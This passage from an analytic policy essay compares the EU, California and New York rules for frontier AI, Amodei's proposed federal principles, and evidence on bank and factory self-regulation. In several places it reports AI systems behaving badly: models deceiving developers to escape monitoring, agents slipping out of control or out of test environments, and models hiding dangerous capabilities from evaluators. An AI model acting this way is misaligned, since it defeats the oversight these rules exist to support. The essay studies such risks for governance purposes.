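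If ChatGPT's designation under the DSA excludes ordinary chat, neither the DSA nor the AI Act would clearly require OpenAI to assess how those conversations affect people. Someone who confides in ChatGPT every day for months may never trigger a web search, so their conversations could fall outside the designation. Article 34 of the DSA covers serious harm to mental wellbeing, but only from the designated service, its related systems and their use. Under the AI Act's code, the developer decides whether such harm is a systemic risk.

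## State laws and federal proposals in the United States

The United States has no federal law on the safety of general-purpose AI models, but two large states have passed their own. California's Senate Bill 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both require large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, but neither gives the state power to stop a model's release. In November 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a federal law that would grant that power.

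### Which developers California covers

SB 53 grew out of a stricter bill, SB 1047. Unlike SB 53, SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024 and convened a group of experts to propose another approach (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53 (Wiener)*, 2025).

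The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers "frontier models", which are those trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. By the formula for training compute, a model trained on 15 trillion tokens reaches California's threshold at about 1.1 trillion parameters. Any company that trains such a model, or starts to, is a frontier developer. Most of the duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, which had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, including their affiliates' revenue. A well-funded start-up with few customers could therefore build a model as capable as its rivals' without needing a safety framework.

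The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading human control. The EU's definition of systemic risk is much broader and includes harm to fundamental rights.

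### What California requires

A large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, reduces the risks, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased models from theft and responds to incidents. It must also cover the company's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around its oversight. The company must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. This means it can lower its standards before telling the public.

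Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model. A large developer's report must also include summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, though the law does not require the developer to use outside evaluators.

Large developers must also assess the risks of models they use internally. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, they send summaries to the California Office of Emergency Services, which mostly deals with disasters such as earthquakes and wildfires. An earlier version of the bill would have made these assessments public, but legislators removed that requirement, according to a California Legislature analysis. The summaries can alert the state to a danger before a model is released, but they cover only what the company chose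 to assess.

A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The definition of an incident is narrow. Theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, whereas the EU code of practice requires a report within five days even if nobody is hurt. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring can count without causing injury, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it.

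The law protects employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of such incidents. They can report a serious danger or a breach of the law to the state attorney general, federal authorities or their managers, and the company cannot retaliate. Large developers must also give them an anonymous internal channel for these reports. Legislators removed contractors from this protection before passing the bill.

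The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that does not publish or report what the law requires, makes misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or fails to follow its own framework. An earlier draft set the maximum at $10 million. A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to face it, although a company could commit several violations.

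### How New York's law differs

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. She mainly objected that the bill imposed broad duties without being specific enough, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, brought the act close to California's law. The two states now have identical requirements for frameworks and transparency reports and the same definition of catastrophic risk, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. New York also adopted California's rules on which models are covered, replacing a test that included training costs above $100 million (MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations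 (RAISE Act)*).

The final version of New York's RAISE Act is weaker in some ways than the bill the legislature first passed. That bill barred the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also required a yearly independent audit of each large developer's safety plan, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The final version, like California's law, only requires a developer to disclose to what extent it used outsiders.

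In other ways New York remains stricter:

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Authority receiving reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Deadline if there is imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Authority's power to write further rules | Narrow | Broad |
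| Special protection for AI whistleblowers | Yes | No |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes the 72-hour deadline as a marked departure from California's law. The states also differ in who receives the reports, which may matter more. New York's Department of Financial Services already supervises banks and insurers, and large developers will pay for its new AI office. They must also file statements with it identifying themselves, according to the encyclopedia entry *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. These statements give New York a register of the companies it supervises. Davis Polk notes that the state attorney general enforces some of the duties and the new office enforces others.

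### What the states can do before a release

Officials in both states can read the developer's framework and the confidential summaries about internal use before a model is released. If the developer breaks its own framework at that stage, the attorney general can seek a penalty even if nobody has been hurt. But neither law gives officials the right to test the model, reject the risk assessment or delay the release. New York's new office could perhaps write rules requiring more detailed information, but it could not create a licensing power that the legislature left out.

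California may soon go much further. On 18 November 2026 the state published a report commissioned by Newsom that recommends letting it issue emergency shutdown orders, put independent monitors inside AI companies and cap "recursive self-improvement", the use of AI to build better AI. In *Policy can still work on short timelines* (2026), Hashim, Irwin and Ford write that the next governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work with the legislature on these recommendations from January. Shutdown orders would give California a power it now lacks, to act before harm occurs, but officials would still need to learn of the danger in time.

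### California's suit against OpenAI

California has already sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face, but under older laws. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of that month (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He filed the suit in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November.

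The suit is based on California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on the law of public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. The state argues that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices and endangered people by testing powerful models without adequate safeguards. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

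SB 53 seems relevant to these facts, since it bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk and requires a large developer to follow its framework on internal use. But it would be a harder basis for the case than the older laws. The attack killed and injured nobody, so the state would probably have to show that the attack met the narrow test for deceptive models before calling it a critical safety incident. SB 53 also provides only for penalties, while the older laws let a judge order OpenAI to change how it works. The state could still cite a breach of SB 53 as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law.

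Bonta is asking for such an order, as well as for restitution, any profits from the alleged violations and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. It takes 400 of these penalties to equal a single maximum penalty under SB 53:

400 × $2,500 = $1 million

The total therefore depends on how the court counts violations. Counting one for each misleading statement would make the sum trivial for OpenAI, but counting one for each customer who relied on a statement could make it very large.

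OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Other companies' failures could help OpenAI argue that its safeguards were reasonable for the time, although it had weeks of warning signs. Those failures would not excuse a misleading statement.

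A lawsuit is an ex post power, and this one came four months after the attack. But a court order could also restrict OpenAI's future experiments, including tests of unreleased models. The order might give California some of the control over internal testing that its legislature did not give a regulator. The judge would first have to find that the tests were a public nuisance, and OpenAI will probably argue that the risk of another attack is too speculative to support that finding.

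### What Amodei proposes

Amodei wants Congress to act before harm occurs. In June 2026, Amodei compared AI models to aircraft, which the Federal Aviation Administration checks before they may carry passengers. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, added that developers had to slow down so that safety work could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, outlines a law that is based on five principles and would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

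The first principle is mandatory risk assessment. A company would assess the risks whenever it began training a new model or using one internally, and would publicly disclose serious incidents. To enforce this, a regulator would have to know that a training run was starting, perhaps from the company's purchases of computing power. Because nobody can test a model before it exists, the company would have to estimate the model's abilities from earlier models and the amount of computing it planned to use, and the regulator would have to judge that estimate.

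Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would then test the finished model. This testing, which SB 53 leaves to the company, would become compulsory. The regulator would need tests that reveal dangerous abilities even when a model hides them, access to a version without safeguards, and a way to tell a competent tester from a lenient one.

The third principle would put evaluators inside the companies with roughly the same access as employees. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, compares them to bank supervisors. The evaluators would check whether safety practices worked as the company described, and could notice problems that never reached a written report. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) similarly calls for outside auditors to have deep, secure access to information that companies do not publish. Anthropic agreed in October to an assessment by METR,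 which reported the next month that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help (*Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, The Straits Times, 2026). A regulator would want to learn such facts early, and would need to guarantee that evaluators could report them without the company's permission.

The government could also block a release, an internal deployment or a training run that presented "an unacceptable risk to the public". Amodei wants a defined administrative process so that officials do not decide arbitrarily or in secret. Under the last principle, which Amodei calls pacing the frontier, a developer could not go ahead with a model that reached a certain level of capability unless the model's safety and security had improved to match. Officials would need to know what the model could do, how well its protections worked and how much danger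 remained, but there is no agreed method for measuring the remaining danger.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks contested judgements are unavoidable because the science of risk assessment is so immature. Lifland still supports the power to block, since the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the risks of their own products. That is a good reason to have the power, but it does not settle who should bear the burden of proof. Officials will rarely be able to stop a training run if they have to prove that the model is dangerous, but a company may be unable to start one if it has to prove that its model is safe.

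### The waiting period

The fourth principle is the most unusual. After it finishes training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait, at first perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using that model to improve future ones. A government agency could lengthen the wait. The company's researchers could keep working with older models in the meantime.

The delay would give people time to study a model before the company used it to help build the next one. The regulator would need to know when training ended, whether the new model was significantly more capable and what the company used it for. Companies improve models in many small steps, so a company could claim that no single step was significant. Permitted work could also be hard to separate from forbidden work. An engineer who asked the new model to fix a fault in the company's training software might be helping both a safety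 project and the next model. The waiting period would be much easier to enforce if Congress also adopted the third principle, because evaluators inside the company could look into such cases.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, with an exception for safety and security work. It also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, modelled how long these measures would delay two milestones:

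| Measure | AI that fully automates AI research | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians of very uncertain forecasts. The results for the longer wait assume that it begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement, which Lifland calls generous. The model estimates that the six-week postponement would cause a delay of only two or three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low.

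Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days absurdly short and wants development to stop. Häggström supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a critical level of capability. If each wait delayed the next generation by its full length, the totals would be:

6 × 14 days = 84 days

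6 × 60 to 90 days = 360 to 540 days

The second total is far above Lifland's estimate, presumably because a company keeps making progress with its older models while it waits. Lifland would prefer a longer wait and a cap on the computing power that companies spend on AI research. To enforce a cap, officials could measure computing power without first deciding whether a model was safe, but they would still have to check that a company had not labelled research as something else.

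Amodei rejects a general pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first. According to Parekh, Amodei thinks American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. A 90-day wait that stopped all progress would use up half of a six-month lead. The actual loss would be smaller, but repeated waits would add up. Lifland concludes that a slowdown long enough to make the risks very small probably requires an agreement with China.

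### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that powerful companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. He argues that the plan imposes fixed costs that large companies can afford but start-ups and makers of small custom models cannot (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

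Compliance costs do weigh more heavily on smaller companies. A programme costing $20 million a year would take 4% of the revenue of a company earning $500 million, but only 0.2% of the revenue of one earning $10 billion. But Amodei's law would not apply to most of the companies Sacks mentions, because they are far from the frontier. The waiting period would also delay the leading company most, since a company far behind would not have a much stronger model to hold back. A start-up trying to catch up with the leaders would have more reason to complain, particularly if it had to pay for evaluators before it had many customers.

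VandeHei and Allen report another reply from safety advocates, that small models can be dangerous too, especially if anyone can download and modify them. This supports Sacks's argument more than it weakens it, because the law would either impose costs on many more companies by covering those models or miss some of the danger by leaving them out.

The charge applies more strongly to a draft bill that Anthropic had quietly shown to members of Congress earlier in the autumn. The government could have blocked a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, and only if that risk came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), developers could have paid their own evaluators,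 provided the payment did not depend on the results. The DSA shares this weakness, because platforms pay their own auditors.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first' approach*, argued that the draft might make it legally harder to prevent a dangerous release. After the backlash, Anthropic said it would revise the bill (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The power Amodei described in November is broader, because it covers training and requires only an "unacceptable" risk. But it is a principle in an essay, and Congress would have to turn it into a legal test.

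Sacks would rather rely on product liability than on government approval, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. He told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026). Liability spares officials from having to predict which models are dangerous, and spares careful companies from paying for careless ones' mistakes. But it works only if victims can prove what caused their losses, and no company could pay for the worst disasters that Amodei has in mind.

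### Federal law as a floor or a ceiling

A federal law could add to the state laws or replace them. For example, Congress might require incident reports within ten days. If the federal rule set only a minimum standard, California's 15-day deadline would be too long, but New York could keep its 72-hour deadline. If the federal rule also barred stricter state rules, New York would have to accept ten days too.

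The Trump administration has tried to limit state AI laws. Congress has been reluctant to help, and in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that had them. Hochul signed the RAISE Act days later, according to the National Law Review. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration needs a court victory or an act of Congress to override one.

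By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law overriding SB 53 or the RAISE Act. The leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September, but VandeHei and Allen report no new laws and no real enforcement since Amodei's first call for a slowdown.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a framework from June, proposed that Congress override some state laws through "surgical" preemption. Federal law would replace state rules on the safety matters it covered and leave states free to regulate others, such as child safety. The company's leaked draft would also have displaced some state laws. Amodei now wants federal law to be a floor, as does Representative Lori Trahan. Her revised FRONTIER Act, outlined on 19 November, also adds recursive self-improvement as a category of catastrophic risk. A floor would let California adopt the shutdown power it is considering,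 which a federal ceiling could prevent.

Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, and their leaders support AI legislation, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). Trump has dismissed calls for regulation and could veto a bill. Congress would then need a two-thirds vote in each house to override the veto.

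## Earlier evidence from factories and banks

The AI Act and the DSA are too new for anyone to know whether they reduce harm. Governments have relied on companies' own risk management for much longer in other industries, and researchers have measured some of the results. American factories that had to plan how to use fewer toxic chemicals reported larger cuts in pollution than other factories. Large German banks that could use their own risk models to calculate their capital requirements underestimated how many borrowers would default.

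### Plans to reduce toxic pollution

In the 1990s, 14 American states adopted planning laws for toxic chemicals. Like the Massachusetts law that Coglianese and Lazer studied, they required a plant to write a plan but not to carry it out.

Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, compared manufacturing plants covered by such laws with those that were not, just over 31,000 in all. The data came from the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal register of the toxic chemicals that plants report releasing each year. Bennear tracked changes in each plant's releases over time, so that a plant that had always been dirtier than its competitors would not distort the result. Plants covered by the laws reduced their releases by more and were more likely to reduce pollution at its source, for example by changing a process so that it needed less of a chemical.

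Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, cite an early version of this research in which plants covered by the laws cut toxic chemicals by nearly 60,000 pounds (about 27 tonnes) more than comparable plants did. This is presumably an average per plant, since a total of 60,000 pounds across thousands of plants would be negligible. Plants vary greatly in size, so a few very large reductions could account for much of the average.

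Research of this kind needs a comparison group. Coglianese and Nash describe a voluntary programme for metal finishers that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) started in 1998. The roughly 300 firms that joined could show improvements since 1992, but they had made many of them before the programme began, so it could not have caused those. Bennear's design avoids this problem, though it cannot entirely rule out that the 14 states differed from the others in some other way that affected pollution, such as stricter enforcement of other environmental laws.

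The larger weakness is that plants report their own releases, and only when they handle more than a certain amount of a chemical. If a plant falls just below that threshold, its remaining releases of that chemical disappear from the register. A related study of Massachusetts estimated that this could explain up to 40% of the decline in reported releases there, according to the EPA progress report *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure*.

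The reporting thresholds do not overturn Bennear's result, because plants in states without planning laws reported to the same federal register. The thresholds would exaggerate the laws' effect only if the laws pushed more plants below them, which is plausible because the laws encouraged plants to use less of each chemical.

Planning probably helped because it made managers look for savings they would not otherwise have looked for. A plant that wastes less of a chemical spends less on buying it and disposing of it, so managers who found such a saving had a reason to act on it even though the law did not require them to. But Coglianese and Nash report that many experts at a Harvard workshop thought the largest environmental improvements needed heavy investment or a different business strategy, and doubted that planning alone would lead to either. Once a plant has made the cheap improvements,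 its next plan may achieve less. Some of the experts, however, expected certain benefits to appear only after years, when the company next designed a product or production line.

Food safety is another favourable case. Coglianese and Crum cite research that found fewer foodborne illnesses after food plants had to adopt Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP) plans.

### How banks set their own capital requirements

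A bank's capital is the part of its funding that comes from its owners. If borrowers fail to repay their loans, the owners bear the losses before depositors and other lenders do. Banks generally prefer to hold less capital than is good for society, partly because they expect governments to rescue them in a crisis, so regulators set a minimum.

Basel I, an international agreement of 1988, sorted bank assets into a few broad groups and gave each group a fixed risk weight. A bank therefore needed the same capital for a risky company loan as for a safe one, although the risky loan earned more interest. Basel II, which Germany introduced in 2007, let banks choose a more precise method, in which they used their own models to estimate the probability that each borrower would default within a year. A formula then converted this estimate into a risk weight.

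Suppose a bank makes an unsecured loan of €100 million to a company. The basic capital requirement is 8% of the loan after applying the risk weight. Under the standard method, the risk weight for a company without an external credit rating is 100%:

€100 million × 100% × 8% = €8 million

If the bank uses its own model and estimates a 0.54% probability of default, the formula gives a risk weight of about 76%:

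€100 million × 76% × 8% = €6.08 million

If the bank reports a probability of 0.38% for the same company, the risk weight falls to about 65%:

€100 million × 65% × 8% = €5.2 million

Lowering its estimate by less than a fifth of a percentage point reduces the capital the bank needs by €880,000, although the loan is as risky as before.

Regulators knew that banks might be tempted to do this, so a supervisor had to approve each model before the bank could use it to calculate capital. The bank had to show that it had used the model internally for at least three years, and after approval it had to check the model against actual defaults every year. This is much stricter than the AI Act, which requires no such approval.

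### Underestimated defaults in Germany

The supervisors could not examine every model at once, so a bank often had some loans under the new method while the models for its other loans were still waiting for approval. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, used this delay to test whether the capital rules affected banks' estimates. Their data came from the central bank's credit register and covered loans by 1,603 German banks. Only 45 of the banks, mostly large ones, had chosen to use their own models, but they made about half of the loans.

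The most convincing test compares estimates for companies that borrowed from two of these banks in the same year. At one bank, the estimated probability of default determined the capital requirement, while at the other the loan was still under the standard method, so the estimate had no effect on capital. Both banks were estimating the chance that the same company would default within a year, so their estimates should have been similar. They were 22% to 29% lower at banks where they determined the capital requirement.

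The low estimates were also wrong. Between 2008 and 2012, banks reported an average default probability of 1.8% for loans under the new method, but between 2.1% and 3.0% of those loans defaulted each year. The recession probably doesn't explain the whole gap, which lasted more than one or two years. The same banks' estimates for loans still waiting for approval were about right in 2008 and slightly too high after that, even though those loans went through the same recession.

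The banks seem to have known more about the risk than they reported. They charged average interest of 8.8% on loans under the new method and 7.9% on the others, which suggests that their loan officers considered the first group riskier. Behn and colleagues had interest rates for only a small part of the sample, but the difference remained when they compared loans to the same company in the same year.

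Banks also underestimated most where they had most to gain. The formula is steepest for very safe borrowers, so a small change in a low estimate saves a lot of capital. Behn and colleagues divided the loans into four equal groups by reported probability and worked out how much capital the banks would have needed if they had used actual default rates:

| Reported probability of default | Capital per €100 lent, using banks' estimates | Capital per €100 lent, using actual defaults |
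|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| 0.1% to 0.4% | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| 0.4% to 1.1% | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Over 1.1% | €13.50 | €14.30 |

Across all the loans, the banks would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital, 76% more than the rules required for the unsecured part of these loans. About €24.4 billion of that comes from the supposedly safest group. Banks with little spare capital also reported lower probabilities for the same company than better-capitalised banks did.

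Behn and colleagues do not accuse the banks of fraud, and they found no sign that banks lowered their estimates for existing loans when the new method took effect. The errors were larger for loans made after the reform, perhaps because staff left out unfavourable information that was hard to verify, such as doubts about a company's managers. The approved models were slightly better than the others at identifying which borrowers were more likely to default. A supervisor who tested only whether a model ranked borrowers correctly would have missed that it underestimated the risk of nearly all of them.

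### The European Central Bank's review

The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, began a review of their models in 2016. Supervisors carried out 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks, according to the ECB's *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (2021). They found more than 5,800 deficiencies, about 30% of which they considered serious.

The number of deficiencies makes the models look worse than they were, partly because some deficiencies arose from unclear rules or from differences in how national authorities had interpreted them. The ECB concluded that banks could go on using their models to calculate capital, but 74% of the 253 decisions it issued or prepared contained at least one restriction, such as a ban on using a model for certain loans or an order to use a more cautious estimate. The restrictions applied immediately where a model had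 made a bank's capital requirement too low, but the bank often had more than a year to correct the fault.

The ECB estimated that its restrictions, together with changes to models that it approved during the review, would raise risk-weighted assets by 12%, or about €275 billion. Risk-weighted assets are a bank's loans and other assets after the risk weights have been applied. At the basic requirement of 8%, the increase means about €22 billion more capital:

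€275 billion × 8% = €22 billion

The 12% is much smaller than the 76% in the German study, but the two figures measure different things, so the gap between them does not show whether banks had become more honest. Behn and colleagues compared estimates for company loans with the defaults that followed, in a period that included a recession. The ECB mainly checked whether models followed the rules, and it covered many more kinds of lending and trading.

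The ECB was also more likely to order a change where the law told banks how to calculate something, such as a default rate. When banks could design their own approach, the ECB often asked them to document, analyse and justify it better. The AI Act gives developers similar freedom in most of their safety work, so the AI Office may find it easier to demand a better explanation than a different decision.

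### A limit on what models can save

In December 2017, regulators agreed on the final version of Basel III, which limits how much capital a bank can save by using its own models. Once the limit applies in full, a bank's total risk-weighted assets cannot be less than 72.5% of what the standard method would give. If all of a bank's loans were like the €100 million loan in the example, the minimum would be:

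€8 million × 72.5% = €5.8 million

A bank that reported a probability of 0.38% would need €5.8 million in capital instead of €5.2 million. A bank that reported 0.54% would still need €6.08 million, because its own estimate already puts it above the minimum. For the supposedly safest group of German loans, the minimum would raise capital from €1.90 to €5.80 per €100 lent, close to the €6.10 that actual defaults would have required.

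The limit works even if the supervisor never discovers that an estimate is too low. But a bank that lends only to very safe companies must hold the same minimum capital as one that merely claims to, which brings back some of the incentive to take risks that Basel II was supposed to remove. Basel III also bars banks from using models for some estimates where they have few past losses to learn from.

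### Why the results differed

Factories and banks both managed their own risks under a public authority, but their incentives differed. Factory managers had a reason to look for problems, because finding a process that wasted chemicals showed them a way to save money. Banks had a reason not to report that a loan was riskier than they had thought, because they would then have to hold more capital.

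Regulators could measure outcomes for both factories and banks, but they could trust the bank data more because a central register records whether each loan defaults. The factory data came from the plants' own reports. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* points out that closer monitoring can raise or lower reported pollution, depending on whether regulators can check the reports. A rise may only mean that plants are reporting more honestly.

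Good data alone did not prevent the banks from underestimating risk, because supervisors also had to find the fault in the model. Many banks had more than 100 models with thousands of parameters, and some of the inputs were matters of judgement. Behn and colleagues found the problem by comparing different banks' risk estimates for the same borrower. A supervisor examining one bank's model at a time could easily miss it. They also found larger errors under the version of the rules that let banks estimate more of the inputs themselves.

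The case for meta-regulation is strongest when a risk is hard to measure, but that also makes it hard for a regulator to tell whether a company has managed the risk well.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

AI developers are in a similar position to the banks. If a developer concludes that a new model is dangerous, it may have to add expensive safeguards or delay a release while competitors go ahead. Security is one exception. A developer loses money if someone steals its model, so it has its own reasons to find weaknesses, much as a factory has reasons to find waste.

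Developers also have more freedom than the banks had. Banks estimated their own risk, but a formula set by law turned the estimate into a capital requirement. Under the EU's code of practice, a developer estimates the risk and also decides how much risk is acceptable. If banks underestimated risk when they controlled only the estimate, there is reason to worry about developers, who also set the limit.

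The interest rates in the German study suggest that officials could check a developer's claims against its business decisions. Those decisions may reveal what the company really believes about a risk, as TikTok's internal figures did about its screen-time tools. If a developer tells customers that a model can do the work of an expert biologist but tells the AI Office that it gives little help with biology, officials should ask the developer to explain the difference.

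Regulators could also copy the study's main comparison by asking two teams to assess the same model, one working for the developer and the other with nothing to gain from the result. If the developer's team repeatedly found less risk, the regulator would have evidence of bias without knowing the true level of risk.

An AI model is easier to test than a loan in one respect, because the test can be repeated. An evaluator can ask a model for dangerous instructions a thousand times and count how often it refuses, while a bank can see only once whether a borrower defaults over the next year. But the refusal rate in a test does not give the probability of a catastrophe, which also depends on how many people want to cause one, what else they would need, and whether anyone would stop them.

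For that probability, regulators have almost no data. The safest quarter of the German loans contained about 59,500 yearly records. The banks' estimates implied about 36 defaults among them, and about 315 occurred, so the error was obvious to anyone who compared the two numbers. With AI, suppose that ten developers operate for five years without a catastrophe, which makes 50 years of experience in total. If each developer had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, independently of the others, the probability of this clean record would be:

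0.99^50 ≈ 61%

If the true chance were ten times smaller, the probability would be:

0.999^50 ≈ 95%

A developer that claimed a risk of 0.1% would probably have a clean record even if the true risk were 1%, so the record would not show whether the claim was accurate. There would be enough data to correct the estimate only after catastrophes had happened.

Banks have a mild version of this problem because large companies and other banks rarely default on their loans. The ECB found serious deficiencies in 96% of its investigations of models for such loans, partly because banks had too little default data of their own. Some banks used external data, and the ECB imposed cautious minimum values on some estimates.

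Neither remedy transfers easily to AI. The Basel limit depends on a standard method for calculating a reasonable amount of capital for any loan, and there is no such method for calculating how much safety a model needs. A regulator could still set minimum safeguards that apply regardless of the developer's own assessment, as the code of practice already does when it requires protection against well-funded criminal groups. Developers could also pool their records of less serious events, such as agents escaping from test environments. Those records would show which controls fail and whether failures are becoming more common, but they could not by themselves show how likely a catastrophe is, because nobody knows how many escapes to expect for each catastrophe.

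## Powers before and after harm compared

The AI Act, the DSA, California's SB 53 and the Basel II banking rules all make companies assess their own risks, but they differ in what a supervisor can check and when.

| | AI Act | DSA | SB 53 | Basel II |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers coverage | Training compute above 10^25 operations, or designation by the Commission | 45 million monthly EU users, followed by designation | Training compute above 10^26 operations; most duties also require revenue above $500 million | A bank's choice to use its own risk models |
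| Who defines the risk | The Act, in general terms; the code names four mandatory risks, and the developer decides what level is acceptable | The law lists four groups of risks; the company interprets them | The law defines catastrophic risk by deaths, injuries and damage; the developer sets capability thresholds | Regulators set the formula; the bank estimates the probability of default |
| Who checks the assessment | The AI Office; under the code, outside evaluators normally test the model too | An auditor whom the company pays, and the Commission | No compulsory outside check; the attorney general can sue | The supervisor |
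| What is public | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce risk | The assessment, the audit report and the company's response, without confidential details | The safety framework and summaries of risk assessments | Summary figures on risk and capital |
| What the regulator can do before release | Read signatories' safety frameworks; its power to demand documents or run tests at this stage is uncertain | Demand documents, but not hold back a new feature | Read summaries about internal use, but not test or delay a model | Refuse a model before the bank uses it to calculate capital |
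| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 6% of worldwide turnover | $1 million per violation | None in the agreement itself; national law sets penalties |

Only Basel II makes a company wait for a supervisor's approval. Its risk is also the only one in the table that officials can routinely check against outcomes, because they can see whether borrowers default. German banks using approved models still underestimated defaults, so the power to refuse approval does little if supervisors cannot tell a good assessment from a bad one.

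The triggers also affect timing. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, so a model can be identified early under the AI Act and SB 53. Under the DSA, the Commission can designate a platform only after it has attracted 45 million users. The Commission designated ChatGPT almost four years after OpenAI launched it in November 2022.

Large companies face very different penalties under the AI Act and California law. A developer with a turnover of $20 billion could owe up to $600 million under the AI Act. California would have to prove 600 separate violations to reach the same sum.

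### Two definitions of systemic risk

The DSA lists systemic risks without defining them, while the AI Act requires a risk to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models and to affect the EU market significantly. Palumbo (2026), in *Charting systemic risk management as a regulatory paradigm in EU digital legislation*, argues that the two definitions may differ little in practice. The AI Act's list of protected interests looks closed but ends with "society as a whole", which could include almost anything. Both laws also rest on the EU's power to remove obstacles to its internal market, so a risk to the "Union market" may be much the same as a risk "in the Union". Palumbo does see a difference in how risks spread, since a platform's risk comes from its reach, whereas a model with few users can pose a systemic risk because of what it can do.

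Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, think the wording matters a great deal and that the DSA identifies systemic risk better. They object to the reference to the market, because discrimination or damage to democracy can be serious without much economic effect. Their main target is the word "specific", which could mean three things:

- Only the most advanced models present this type of risk. This would exclude even cyberattacks, because older models can help with those too.
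- The most advanced models make the risk much greater than weaker models do.
- The risk comes from an ability that advanced models have, such as writing text, even if weaker models share it.

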